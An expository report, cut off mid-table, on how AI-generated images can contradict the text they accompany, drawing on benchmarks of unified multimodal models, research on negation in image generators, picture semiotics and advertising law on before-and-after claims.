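# When AI-Generated Images Contradict Their Text, and Which One Viewers Believe

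## What it means for a generated picture and its text to disagree

Many AI systems now answer questions with both text and a generated picture. Ideally the picture illustrates the text, but sometimes the two conflict, and a person who looks mainly at the picture can end up believing something the text contradicts.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain dietary supplement helps against baldness. The chatbot writes that no study has shown the supplement to regrow hair. Beside this sentence it places a picture that it has just generated, in the before-and-after style of advertisements: a bald head on the left, and on the right the same head with thick hair. Assume that the sentence is correct. The picture contains no words, so it contains no false sentence either. A viewer can still easily take it to mean that the supplement works. (The man does not exist, of course, and nobody photographed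 him before or after anything.)

An answer can reach the viewer as written text, spoken words or pictures. Each of these forms is a *channel*, which researchers usually call a modality. A *claim* is anything that can be true or false, and an *implied claim* is one that viewers take from an output although no sentence in it states it, such as "the supplement works" in the hair picture. A *cross-modal contradiction* occurs when the text and the picture in one output support claims that cannot both be true. An output has *cross-modal faithfulness* when its pictures suggest nothing that its text denies, and vice versa.

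Let T be the set of claims that the text supports and P the set of claims that viewers take from the picture. The output contains a contradiction if some claim in T and some claim in P cannot both be true. Otherwise, it is faithful. Faithfulness does not require truth, so a chatbot that wrote "this supplement regrows hair" beside the same picture would be faithful but wrong. Because P depends on viewers, inspecting the output is not always enough to find a contradiction, and sometimes one has to ask people what they took the picture to mean.

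"Cannot both be true" is a demanding test, and the hair example meets it on only one reading. If viewers take from the picture only that the supplement regrows hair, the answer is misleading but not contradictory, because an unproven supplement might still work. But a before-and-after pair looks like a record of a result, so viewers may conclude that somebody tested the supplement and the test succeeded. That conclusion does conflict with the sentence "no study has shown it". The sentence "the supplement does not regrow hair" would contradict the picture on either reading, but a careful chatbot often has no grounds for writing it. Often it can honestly report only that evidence is missing, which leaves viewers to infer the rest from the picture.

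### Literal, implied and quantitative contradictions

In a *literal* contradiction, the picture shows something the text says is absent. For example, a chatbot writes in a recipe that a cake contains no nuts, but draws walnuts on the icing. Colours, positions and other properties can also clash, as when the instructions call for the blue cable and the drawing has the red one plugged in. Anyone who can recognise what the picture shows can find these contradictions without a theory of how viewers think.

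*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,000 questions that call for answers in both text and images, includes a real output that comes close to a literal contradiction. One question asks why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty. The right answer is that a spiral staircase leads up to a viewing platform inside the crown. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash drew a nonexistent platform outside, above the statue. That picture would literally contradict a sentence that correctly placed the visitors inside the crown.

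In another answer to the same question, the picture omits something without contradicting the text. According to the text, people can stand inside the crown, but the picture shows no one behind the crown's windows. The graders reasonably marked this as a failure, since the question called for a picture that helps to explain. But people could still enter the crown even if it is empty in the picture. Many failures in illustrated answers are probably omissions like this, and counting them as contradictions will make contradictions look more common than they are.

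The hair picture is an *implied* contradiction. Neither the bald head nor the head with hair is wrong on its own, and someone who compared the objects in the picture with the nouns in the text would find a good match, since both are about hair. The conflict arises only when a viewer infers that the supplement caused the change from one head to the other.

*Quantitative* contradictions concern amounts. The clearest case is a chart whose bars do not match the numbers printed on them. Suppose the chatbot's answer about the supplement includes a chart with one bar labeled "20%", the share of men on the placebo who reported thicker hair, and another labeled "22%", the share of men on the supplement who did. The chatbot draws the second bar three times as tall as the first, but on an axis that starts at zero it should be only 1.1 times as tall. People who only glance at the bars would conclude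 that the supplement works well, even though the difference between the printed numbers could easily be chance. The text and the picture are part of the same image here, because the printed labels are text and the bars are picture.

The border between quantitative and implied contradictions is blurry. If the vertical axis starts at 19 instead of zero, bars for 20 and 22 rise one unit and three units above the baseline, so the second bar is now correctly three times as tall. If the chart marks its axis clearly, the heights match the numbers and the quantitative contradiction is gone. But a hurried viewer sees the same two bars as before and may draw the same conclusion, which the chart now only implies.

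### Systems that write and draw

A *unified model* is a single AI model that both interprets and generates text and images. In the older arrangement, which is still common, a language model writes the text and passes a description to a separate image generator, which receives nothing else from the conversation. Part of the appeal of a unified model is that it might keep track of how its text and images relate. However, *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing unified models produce either text or images at one time, and someone has to specify which in advance.

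*Interleaved output* is an answer in which generated text and generated images alternate, as in an illustrated repair manual or a travel guide. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *UniWeaver*, write such an answer as a list of pairs:

Y = [(c₁, I₁), (c₂, I₂), …, (c_N, I_N)]

Each c is a passage of text for the reader, each I is the image that goes with it, and N is the number of pairs. The hair answer has N = 1, and a repair manual with six steps has N = 6. Each passage in the manual can conflict with its own image, which gives six places to check. It can also conflict with any other image. For example, step 2 might tell the reader to keep the appliance unplugged from then on, while the drawing for step 5 shows it plugged in. Checking every passage against every image takes N² comparisons, or 36 for the manual.

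A picture and its text can disagree even when one model generates both. Chen and colleagues observe that unified models generally lack built-in support for coordinating text with images, and *Modal Aphasia* (2025) documents a model that could draw certain artworks well but made over seven times more factual errors when it described them in words. The definitions above apply whether one model or three produced the answer, because the viewer sees a single answer from one chatbot either way.

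### Two problems that resemble this one

Li and colleagues note that most tests of unified models are of two kinds. In one, the model receives an image and answers a question about it in text. In the other, it receives a written description and produces an image. Each involves a different kind of mismatch between text and image, and both are easy to confuse with the disagreement this report covers.

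An image has poor *prompt fidelity* when it departs from the prompt, the description it was supposed to follow. The prompt is usually a different piece of writing from the text that appears next to the image. For every pair in the list, for example, the system that Chen and colleagues built writes a passage c for the reader and a separate prompt p for the image generator. An image can follow p exactly and still contradict c. This probably happened with the hair picture, where the prompt described a man before and after using a hair supplement and the generator produced exactly that. An image can also depart from its prompt without contradicting the text. If a user asks for a green bottle and gets a brown one, the image doesn't match the prompt, but the answer contains no contradiction as long as the text never mentions the colour.

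The other neighbouring problem is how models handle contradictions in the material they are given. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) pairs photographs with captions that name a wrong object or attribute, and tests whether models notice. *MMPCBench* (2026) includes conflicts between text and image as one type of flawed question, which it calls "cross-modal contradiction". In both cases researchers planted the conflict for a model to deal with, whereas in the hair example the model created the conflict and a person has to deal with it. A model that is good at noticing contradictions is not necessarily good at avoiding them in its own output, although noticing them becomes relevant again when a model judges other models' answers.

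One detail of *MMPCBench* does carry over. Its instructions for writing the flawed questions require that text and image count equally, so that nobody can resolve the conflict by disregarding one of them, and that the right answer depend on the disputed fact. The question then has no single correct answer, and the proper response is to say so. A person looking at the hair answer is in a similar position, but nobody has told them that there is a conflict or whether to trust the sentence over the picture.

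### Products that answer in text and pictures

The best documented example in wide use is ChatGPT, which OpenAI has changed a good deal during 2026. Users can ask it for a picture in ordinary language, and OpenAI's April guide, *Creating images with ChatGPT* (2026), advises that one to three clear sentences are usually enough. The same month, OpenAI released Images 2.0, an image model meant to produce better infographics, teaching materials and explanatory pictures. It could also make a connected series of up to eight images in one pass, according to heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. Explanatory pictures matter most here because people look at them to learn what something is like.

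In September, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT and the image models it sells to developers were generating more than 3 billion images a week (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). All ChatGPT users have access to the feature. The total includes posters, portraits and product photographs as well as illustrations for factual answers, so it indicates the scale of image generation but not how many answers could contain a contradiction. On November 4, OpenAI introduced the next version, Images 2.6, which adds short animations (Oberoi, *ChatGPT finally adds the image tool the internet has been waiting for*, 2026). Animations are an even more natural way to tell a before-and-after story.

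In October, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users, including free users, its GPT-6 model and a feature called Intelligent UI. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now combine its text with graphics, charts, buttons and forms, depending on the question. *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (Huxiu, 2026) describes OpenAI's own demonstration, which starts with a question about how a seven-speed bicycle works. ChatGPT responds with a diagram inside the conversation, and when the user clicks on a part, the diagram highlights it and an explanation of its function appears.

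OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 specifically to judge when an answer needs a visual layout. The user in the bicycle example therefore never has to ask for a picture, and may have no idea what it should look like. Someone who prompts for a poster can compare the result with what they had in mind, but someone trying to understand gears has only the answer to go by. If they read that a larger rear sprocket makes climbing easier but saw the smallest one highlighted in the diagram, they would have to notice the mismatch without knowing the subject.

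Other systems besides ChatGPT do this. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Google's Gemini that also return text and images in response to one question, along with five open-source models. All of these are older than the systems most people use at the end of 2026.

### How often it happens, and what viewers make of it

Existing benchmark scores do not show how often systems produce contradictory answers. The best model that Li and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, earned 66.4 points out of 100, but it lost points for omissions, misspelt labels and weak explanations as well as for contradictions. The benchmark in *UniWeaver* does rate how well images and text align, but this rating makes up only a tenth of the total, so an answer that failed on alignment and met every other requirement would still score 90 out of 100.

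The other question is what viewers conclude. Someone who sees the hair answer might trust the sentence, trust the picture, settle on something in between ("it probably helps a little"), or notice the conflict and trust neither. The same person might also believe the sentence today and remember only the picture next month. Very few experiments have shown people a contradictory picture and text from a single AI system. Most of what psychologists and communication researchers know comes from news photographs, charts, advertisements and deepfakes, where the picture and the words often have different makers. A newspaper reader who spots a mismatch can blame the picture desk and still trust the reporter, but a chatbot's user can't divide the blame this way because the sentence and the picture come from the same source. Whether that makes people more or less suspicious of the answer is an open question.

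## How a picture makes a claim that no sentence states

Someone who concludes from the hair picture that the supplement works has added that claim themselves, because the picture shows only two heads. It has no equivalent of "because", which would link the new hair to the supplement, or of "might", which would mark that link as a guess. It also has no equivalent of "not". A writer can add that word to a sentence to deny that the supplement regrows hair, but an illustrator who has drawn a full head of hair has no ordinary way to add "and this doesn't happen".

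### What pictures have no words for

Sol Worth, a filmmaker who became a communication scholar, made the point about "not" in a 1975 essay, "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". Gross (1980), in *Sol Worth and the Study of Visual Communications*, sets out the argument. Every picture leaves out almost everything, so an omission can't single out the thing that the maker wants to deny. A drawing of a plain cake lacks walnuts, but it also lacks candles and a baker, and a viewer can't tell from the drawing that the walnuts are the point. Worth knew about no-smoking signs, of course. He counted them as language in visual form, and people do have to learn what the red bar means, much as they learn a word. (Image generators often mishandle "no" in a prompt as well, but that is a fault in the generators, whereas Worth's point also holds for a human illustrator.)

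Worth thought that a picture on its own is neither true nor false and does not automatically affirm what it shows. It acquires a meaning when viewers assume that somebody arranged it to tell them something and apply what they know about how people make pictures.

In *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?*, Messaris accepts that pictures lack a standard counterpart of "not" but doubts that this is a weakness. One of his examples is a July 2008 *New Yorker* cover that showed Barack Obama dressed as a Muslim, with an American flag burning in the fireplace. The magazine meant to mock the rumours about him, but critics complained that without a caption the cover looked like the rumours themselves. Messaris points out that readers also misunderstand satire written entirely in words, so the missing "not" can't be the whole explanation, though Worth's theory seems to fit this case well.

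Messaris argues that pictures' lack of explicit grammar helps them persuade. A 2008 advertisement against Obama put his image next to those of Paris Hilton and Britney Spears. The words stated only that he was an even bigger star and wasn't ready to lead. Messaris suspects that the images also hinted at less flattering similarities, which viewers might have resisted if a sentence had listed them, and which the ad's makers could deny having mentioned. LibreTexts' *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, a textbook chapter that draws on his work, adds that viewers have to work out the connection themselves, and that people may be more easily persuaded by ideas they helped to construct. This is plausible, but the chapter offers no experiment comparing a pictured claim with the same claim in words.

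### From two heads to a tested cure

It is easier to see what viewers add to the hair picture if one goes through it slowly.

From the drawing alone, the two heads could belong to two brothers or to one man with and without a wig.

By convention, viewers see the two halves of the drawing as one man at two times. The faces match, and viewers who read from left to right take the left side as earlier. If the halves were swapped, the drawing would be about hair loss. Messaris calls this kind of contrast "a fairly stable rhetorical convention". His example is Tom Brokaw's book *The Greatest Generation*, which pairs photographs of people taken before they returned from the Second World War with photographs taken long afterwards. Viewers don't assume that a product caused the change in those pairs. The convention shows them which picture comes first, but they need other information to infer the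 cause.

In the hair answer, it comes from the conversation. The user asked whether a supplement helps against baldness, and a viewer will normally assume that a picture in the answer relates to the question. The supplement is the only possible cause anyone has mentioned. Gross describes how film viewers learn to make this kind of inference. They first notice that two things appear next to each other, and then learn to treat the order as somebody's way of telling them something. In the film *Strike*, Sergei Eisenstein cut from a foreman who had informed on the workers to a jackal. Audiences understand the cut as comparing the informer to a jackal, although no title card says so.

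The contradiction also requires viewers to conclude that somebody tested the supplement successfully, which may depend on how they interpret the picture. Worth and Gross distinguished two ways of interpreting what a picture shows. In attribution, viewers treat it as an event that simply happened and ask what caused it. In inference, they treat it as a message and ask what its maker wanted to convey. A viewer of a realistic before-and-after picture could conclude by attribution that "a camera recorded this man's hair growing back", or by inference that "the chatbot is telling me that the supplement regrows hair". Both conclusions are claims that the supplement works, but only the first treats the picture as a record of a result. A realistic picture therefore probably conflicts more sharply with the text than a cartoon of the same two heads, even though neither records anything when it is generated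 by AI.

### Why a sentence of denial does not remove the claim

Philosophers call a meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it an *implicature*. Emanuel Viebahn gives an example in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019). Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party, and he answers, "I have to work late." Anne concludes that he isn't going, though he hasn't said so. Bert could have prevented that conclusion by adding "but I'll come afterwards". If the hair picture also works by implicature, one might expect the sentence about missing studies to cancel the picture's implied claim in the same way.

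But Bert's addition would refer to what he had just said, whereas the chatbot's sentence does not mention the picture. A viewer can accept both by concluding that no study has shown *yet* that the supplement works, but that it worked for this man. This is a sensible way to reconcile the text and the picture, and it leaves the viewer with a false belief. To cancel the implicature, the chatbot would have to write something like "the man in this picture is invented, and nobody has recorded a result like his", which might leave little reason to include the picture.

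The blunter sentence "the supplement does not regrow hair" would rule out this reconciliation, but it would still leave a picture of regrown hair on the screen. Even in language, negation may not fully remove the denied idea from a reader's mind. Research reviewed in *When we say no we mean no* (Giora, Heruti and colleagues, 2008) suggests that people who read "the dress is not pretty" first represent the dress as pretty for a fraction of a second. Some researchers think people always then suppress the denied idea and replace it with its opposite, while Giora and colleagues think people often keep it in mind if the context gives them a reason to.

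Giora and colleagues tested whether crossed-out pictures work similarly. They showed 30 students 20 pictures with a cross or similar mark over them, along with 12 unmarked ones, and asked them to rate how well various sentences captured each picture's message on a scale from one to seven. For a crossed-out open door, for example, the students could rate a sentence about *not* opening it and one about closing it. Sentences that kept the crossed-out idea and negated it averaged 5.27, against 3.80 for sentences that replaced it with its opposite and 1.77 for loosely related ones. The ratings show which wording people prefer as a reading of a sign, not what they still have in mind a minute later, and the researchers call for measurements of viewers' thinking as it happens. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a red cross over the thick hair would simply make viewers think of a bald man. The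 experiments on warnings later in this report test more directly whether denials change what people believe.

### The case that pictures can assert

Some researchers argue that pictures can do more than suggest. *Can pictures say no or not* examines a set of advertisements, partly through a small pilot study, and concludes that pictures can express negation. Barceló Aspeitia, in *Words and Images in Argumentation*, argues that words and images play essentially the same role in arguments, since both convey complete claims with the help of context. Bert's answer supports this, because someone who didn't know about the party would learn from it only that he had to work late. If a sentence that needs context can still convey a claim, it seems inconsistent to say that a picture can't.

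Viebahn goes further and argues that people can lie with pictures. In August 1997 the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed an edited photograph in which Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. Many philosophers define lying as *saying* something one believes to be false, and on that definition the photograph was at most misleading. Viebahn thinks lying depends instead on commitment. Bert can truthfully, if pedantically, protest that he never claimed he would miss the party. The newspaper had committed itself to the claim that the two were facing each other, because it could not truthfully deny having made it.

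Lewerentz and Viebahn, in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, argue that people can also use accurate, unedited pictures to assert something false. Ordinary speakers seem to agree. Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023), in *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication with words and with pictures, and found that the everyday meaning of "lie" covers pictures.

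If deniability is the test, the hair picture resembles Bert's answer more than *The Mirror*'s photograph. The company behind the chatbot could reply that the picture only shows what users of the supplement hope for, and cite the sentence as proof that it never claimed more. Whether a picture asserts a claim or only implies it therefore matters a good deal for blame, but less for the viewer, who may form the same false belief either way.

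### Decoration, illustration and evidence

How much a picture adds to a claim also depends on what viewers think the picture is for. A *decorative* image, such as a photograph of a comb beside the answer about baldness, makes the page more attractive. An *illustrative* image, such as a diagram of where a hair follicle sits in the skin, helps to explain something. A *probative* image, such as the before-and-after picture, is one that viewers take as evidence. One way to tell them apart is to imagine learning that somebody made the picture up. That wouldn't matter for the comb, and an invented follicle can still explain real ones, but an invented before-and-after picture would no longer count as evidence.

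Brennen, Simon and Nielsen (2021), in *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, looked at how often pictures played such roles in false or misleading claims about COVID-19. They drew a random sample from 1,253 fact-checks from the first three months of 2020 and kept the 96 items that contained an image or video and were still accessible. Two people classified each item by the main function of its visuals:

| Function of the visuals | Share of items | Example |
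|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the claim | 52% | A diseased chicken, supposedly infected with COVID-19 |
| Illustration or emphasis | 39% | A cigarette beside the claim that smoking may prevent infection |
| Impersonation of an authority | 9% | A fake order with a health ministry's seal |

Most of the visual evidence was genuine but mislabelled. In 35% of all items, the post described an unaltered image or video as something it wasn't, for example by presenting a COVID-19 testing kit as a new vaccine. Only about 10% of the items contained manipulated visuals, and Brennen and colleagues found no deepfakes. A classifier that inspected each picture on its own would have missed most of these cases, because the false claim came from the words and the picture together.

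The study shows that pictures often serve as evidence in misinformation that fact-checkers choose to examine. It can't show how often they do so in chatbot answers, and it did not measure what viewers believed. Its pictures also supported false text, while the hair picture undermines correct text. A fact-checker can trace a mislabelled photograph to its real origin and find out that the "vaccine" is a testing kit, but the man in the hair picture has no real origin to trace.

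Demaine's *Seeing Is Deceiving* recounts a 1965 US Supreme Court case about invented visual evidence. In a television commercial for shaving cream, someone applied the cream to sandpaper and shaved it clean with a razor. The "sandpaper" was Plexiglas sprinkled with sand. The company argued that its cream could shave real sandpaper, which was true, although it took longer than in the commercial. The Court still found the commercial deceptive, because viewers believed they were seeing proof. By the same reasoning, the before-and-after picture would be objectionable even if the supplement worked.

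### How the law reads claims out of pictures

Advertising regulators have had to decide for decades what a picture claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, uses a test called *net impression*. It considers the advertisement as a whole and asks what a reasonable consumer would take from it. Charts and other images count as well as text, and what matters is how consumers understand them, whatever the advertiser intended, as JD Supra explains. The last point makes the test useful for chatbots, since nobody has to settle whether a model intended anything. (The test comes from the law on selling products, though, and an answer that sells nothing may fall outside that law.)

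Demaine counted about 110 cases between 1970 and 2011 in which the FTC alleged that an advertisement deceived mainly through its visuals. Nearly a fifth of them involved deceptive before-and-after pictures. She considers 110 very few, given how much advertising relies on images, and complains that regulators still concentrate on words. Courts accept that viewers discount some pictures. When a razor company's commercials showed a competitor's razor spitting flames, the court held that consumers were unlikely to expect the razor to do this at home.

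The FTC's guidance on health products includes an example very similar to the hair answer. According to Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), an advertisement that shows people in lab coats and uses words like "research center" implies scientific support. Adding that "no clinical study has been performed on the product" does not correct this impression, because a disclosure that contradicts an advertisement's message is ineffective. Jones Day's *FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023) adds that a disclosure is insufficient if it leaves even "a significant minority" of consumers misled, and that a claim made visually needs a visual disclosure.

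Demaine reports that courts have often been more forgiving and are likely to accept a disclosure that consumers can notice and understand. She discusses a Volvo commercial in which a monster truck crushed a row of cars and left only the Volvo intact. The advertiser had reinforced the Volvo and weakened the other cars, and Demaine thinks the commercial would probably have been acceptable if it had disclosed this. The two positions may be compatible, because disclosing the reinforcement explains what viewers see, so the picture no longer supports the false claim, while disclosing that no clinical study has been performed does not explain the lab coats.

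In the 2015 *Teekanne* case (C-195/14), the EU Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about a product with an accurate ingredients list. The German company Teekanne sold a fruit tea whose name referred to raspberry and vanilla, in a box with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers. The tea contained neither, nor any flavouring obtained from them. The Court held that labelling can mislead despite an accurate list if the packaging as a whole suggests that an ingredient is present and only the list reveals that it isn't. The case resembles an illustrated chatbot answer more than most advertising cases do, because one producer supplied both a correct text and a picture that contradicted it. But the tea's name also suggested the missing ingredients, and shoppers had to look for the list, whereas the chatbot's sentence is right beside the image.

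A picture can also weaken a text without contradicting it. Television advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States have to state the main risks, but a narrator may warn of liver damage while a cheerful family walks along a beach. The scene doesn't contradict the warning, but it may keep viewers from taking it in. In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a rule that forbids sounds or visuals likely to interfere with viewers' understanding of the risks, and requires television advertisements to show the risks as text while the narrator speaks them. Companies had to comply by November 20, 2024.

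### Asking viewers what a picture claims

When regulators and advertisers disagree about what an advertisement implies, they need evidence. An FTC document (2002) lists several kinds, including the advertisement itself (if its words and images are clear enough), marketing materials, consumer surveys, and expert testimony. Lawyers call the surveys *copy tests*.

The FTC used a survey in its case against the sellers of the Ab Force, a belt that stimulated the abdominal muscles with electricity. The sellers conceded that claims about losing weight and gaining well-defined muscles would be false, but denied that their advertisements made them. The FTC decided that the advertisements did, based partly on the muscular men and trim women who wore the belt in the television commercials. The survey compared the real advertisement with a control advertisement, and the FTC (2004) defended both the control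 and the questions in its filings. The defence argued that the survey was unreliable and that such surveys must control for background "noise".

Noise is a serious problem here. Some people will say that an advertisement promised weight loss because they expect this of any exercise product, and others tend to answer yes to everything. The control group shows how common such answers are without the disputed material. For the hair answer, one group could see the sentence with the before-and-after picture, and another could see the same sentence with a picture of the supplement bottle. Both would answer the question "Does this answer suggest that someone has tested the supplement successfully?" Suppose 45% of the first group and 15% of the second say yes. The effect of the picture is then

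45% − 15% = 30 percentage points.

Without the control, a reader would have attributed all 45% to the before-and-after picture. The estimate still depends on the choice of control, because a bottle with a medical-looking label might itself suggest that someone had tested the supplement. A third group that saw only the sentence would show whether it does.

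## Why one model can write one thing and draw another

A survey can show that the hair answer misleads people, but it can't explain why one chatbot wrote one thing and drew another. In some systems, this happens because the part that drew the picture never received the sentence. In others, the same model writes and draws, and the two can still disagree.

### Four ways to connect words and pictures

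In the oldest common design, a language model writes a prompt for a separate image generator, which never receives anything the prompt leaves out, such as the missing studies. The generator can lose more meaning when its text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. Many generators use CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images. CLIP handles negation poorly, and *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that generators that use it often draw objects the prompt excluded.

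In a second design, the language model passes on an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents meaning, instead of a written prompt. A *diffusion model* then makes the image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, and the embedding influences the result of each step. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BLIP3-o and Qwen-Image this way.

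An embedding can hold more than a short prompt, and could include the fact that evidence is missing. But the diffusion model learned to use embeddings from pictures and their descriptions. If none of those examples called for a different picture when evidence was missing, it will probably draw the same thick hair either way. Connecting a language model to an image generator doesn't always make the generator better, either. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OmniGen2, which they say uses FLUX.1-dev as its image generator. On requests where the model has to work out whom to draw, such as a photo of the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, OmniGen2 got 36% right and FLUX.1-dev on its own got 57%.

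The third design uses one network to generate both text and images. Language models write by predicting one *token* after another, where a token is a word or part of a word. An encoder can also turn pictures into tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, so a single network can learn to predict both kinds. A decoder then converts the visual tokens into pixels. Emu3 and Janus-Pro work roughly like this, and the text such a network has already written can influence the image it generates.

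The image may lose meaning that the model's visual tokens never captured. Chameleon and Emu3 learned their visual tokens only by reconstructing pictures, while Seed-X and VILA-U also tied theirs to what the pictures mean. *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that Seed-X and VILA-U were more consistent when converting between text and images. With only four models, though, some other difference between them could explain the result.

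In the fourth design, which BAGEL uses, there are two sets of weights (the numbers that a network adjusts during training), one for understanding and one for drawing. The two sets share *attention*, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. The drawing half can therefore make use of the sentence. But a fact stored in the weights of the text half reaches the picture only if it leaves some trace in the tokens, and only if the drawing half has learned what to do with that trace. (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, nevertheless list BAGEL among the models with shared weights, so these categories are not very firm.)

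For the most popular products, outsiders can't tell which of the four designs caused a mistake. *Modal Aphasia* notes that the exact architecture of GPT-5 is unknown, although its skill at editing a picture over several messages suggests that it represented words and images in some shared form.

### Text that comes before its picture

Systems often write a passage first and draw the accompanying image afterwards. If c is the passage and I is the image, the probability of a particular pair is

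P(c, I) = P(c) × P(I | c)

where P(I | c) is the probability of the image given the passage. The first factor, P(c), can't depend on the image, because there is no image yet. When a chatbot writes "the cake below has plain icing", it is making a prediction, even though the sentence reads like a description. If walnuts then appear on the icing, the sentence describes a picture that doesn't exist.

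Drawing first would give P(I) × P(c | I), and the text could describe the actual picture, but the picture would have to come before the explanation it illustrates. Some newer systems plan more carefully. PhotoWorkout's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2* describes a reasoning step that Images 2.0 runs before drawing. Such a plan can improve the prompt, but like text written first, it is made before the picture exists.

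A system can also write first, then examine the finished picture and correct whichever half is wrong, but this works only if it detects the error. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro compares its pictures with the prompt, and *Banana100* (2026) collected the summaries of its reasoning. In rare cases the model detected a mismatch and redrew the picture. More often the summaries showed full confidence, even when the picture completely failed to match the prompt. Because the model compares the picture with the prompt, even a perfectly reliable check would pass the hair picture.

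### A room without an elephant

Image generators have trouble leaving things out. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, where a language model expanded requests into longer prompts. After repeated requests for pictures without a pink elephant, the elephant became more prominent.

One likely cause is the captions that generators learn from. Someone describing a photograph of a living room mentions the sofa but has no reason to mention an absent elephant. *Generative Image Models do NOT "Know" how to interpret "No"* (Kulkarni, 2025), a student research poster, cites a count in which fewer than 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large training set, contained a negation word. A generator can therefore learn what an elephant looks like from many pictures while getting little practice with words like "without".

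The largest test of the problem so far appeared in November 2026. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired each prompt with its opposite, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one. Three image-recognition programs then rated how clearly the lamp appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1. If R⁺ is the combined rating when the prompt asks for the lamp and R⁻ the rating when it excludes the lamp, the score is

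NSI = R⁺ − R⁻

A generator that always followed the word "without" would score close to 1, and one unaffected by it would score about 0. The three open models (FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5) all scored below 0.04, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the average of the open models, and Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

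One of the recognition programs gave almost the same rating to every picture, which pulls all the scores towards zero, so a score of 0.09 doesn't mean that a generator obeys 9% of such prompts. The automatic labels also agreed poorly with people's judgments. The human check is easier to interpret. Annotators who hadn't seen the prompts found the unwanted object or property (such as a pitcher plant being open) in 87% of the FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image pictures that should have lacked it. Nobody repeated this check for the closed models.

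The wording of a negation affects whether image generators follow it. Given "There is not an ambulance on the road", all three open generators drew an ambulance. Given "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing", FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image left the tiger out, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it. In general, the open generators handled words that contain the negation in their meaning, such as "dirty" for "not clean", better than "no" and "not". A chatbot requesting an image of a cake without walnuts may therefore get a better result by asking for plain icing.

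*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested colours, materials and spatial relations instead of absent objects, using 211,200 images from eleven open model configurations. When a prompt asked for one object in a given colour, such as a red cup, 85% of the images were correct, compared with 31% when it asked for a non-red cup. Most cups aren't red, so leaving the word "red" out of the prompt would probably have given better results, but the researchers didn't test a prompt that simply asked for a cup. Of all the failed requirements in the test, both positive and negative, 41.5% were cases in which the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

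It's less clear how much the text encoder contributes to these errors. *SpaceVLM* removed the unwanted concept from the encoded prompt in an older generator, which improved its accuracy on negation by up to 37% on a set of 107 prompts. But when Elfatairy and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version whose encoder handles negation better, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in another setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Still, a better encoding of "not red" presumably helps only if the rest of the generator can use it.

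Image models can get amounts wrong in a similar way. In *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026), Qwen-Image drew ripples after the prompt told it to avoid them, and it split a picture in half when the prompt asked for one area to fill 31.5% of it. If that area showed the share of people a treatment had helped, the image would contradict the number in the text.

None of these tests included ChatGPT Images 2.0 or its successors, which may well do better. The available evidence on Images 2.0 is informal. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks each new generator to draw a spider without its left front leg. Gemini acknowledged that it had failed, but its spider still had eight legs. Images 2.0 removed the wrong leg.

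These failures of prompt fidelity contradict the text beside the picture only when that text contains the same denial as the prompt. This would happen if a chatbot wrote "this cake contains no nuts" and copied the sentence into its prompt. Even a generator that obeyed every "no" could still draw the hair picture.

### Questions that models answer in text but not in images

Researchers have also tested whether a model that gets something right in text can get it right in an image, and the reverse. Nearly all of these tests request the text and the image separately, then compare them. When a model illustrates its own answer, it may have its text available while generating the image, which could make the two more consistent, or it may pass on a prompt that omits the important part. The percentages below therefore don't estimate how often the text and images in illustrated answers contradict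 each other.

The test with the most dramatic results is VGUBench, by Jiang and colleagues. It contains 2,164 questions from nine existing tests, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming among other subjects. There are three tasks:

- answer the question in text;
- answer the same question by generating an image with the answer written on it, in white letters on black;
- copy a given answer into such an image, with no question to solve.

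An AI judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored every output from 0 to 5 for legibility, completeness and correctness. The table shows the average correctness scores as percentages. The first seven models are unified, and the last three are image generators, which did only the image tasks.

| Model | Answer in text | Answer in an image | Copy into an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
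| BLIP3-o | 83.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
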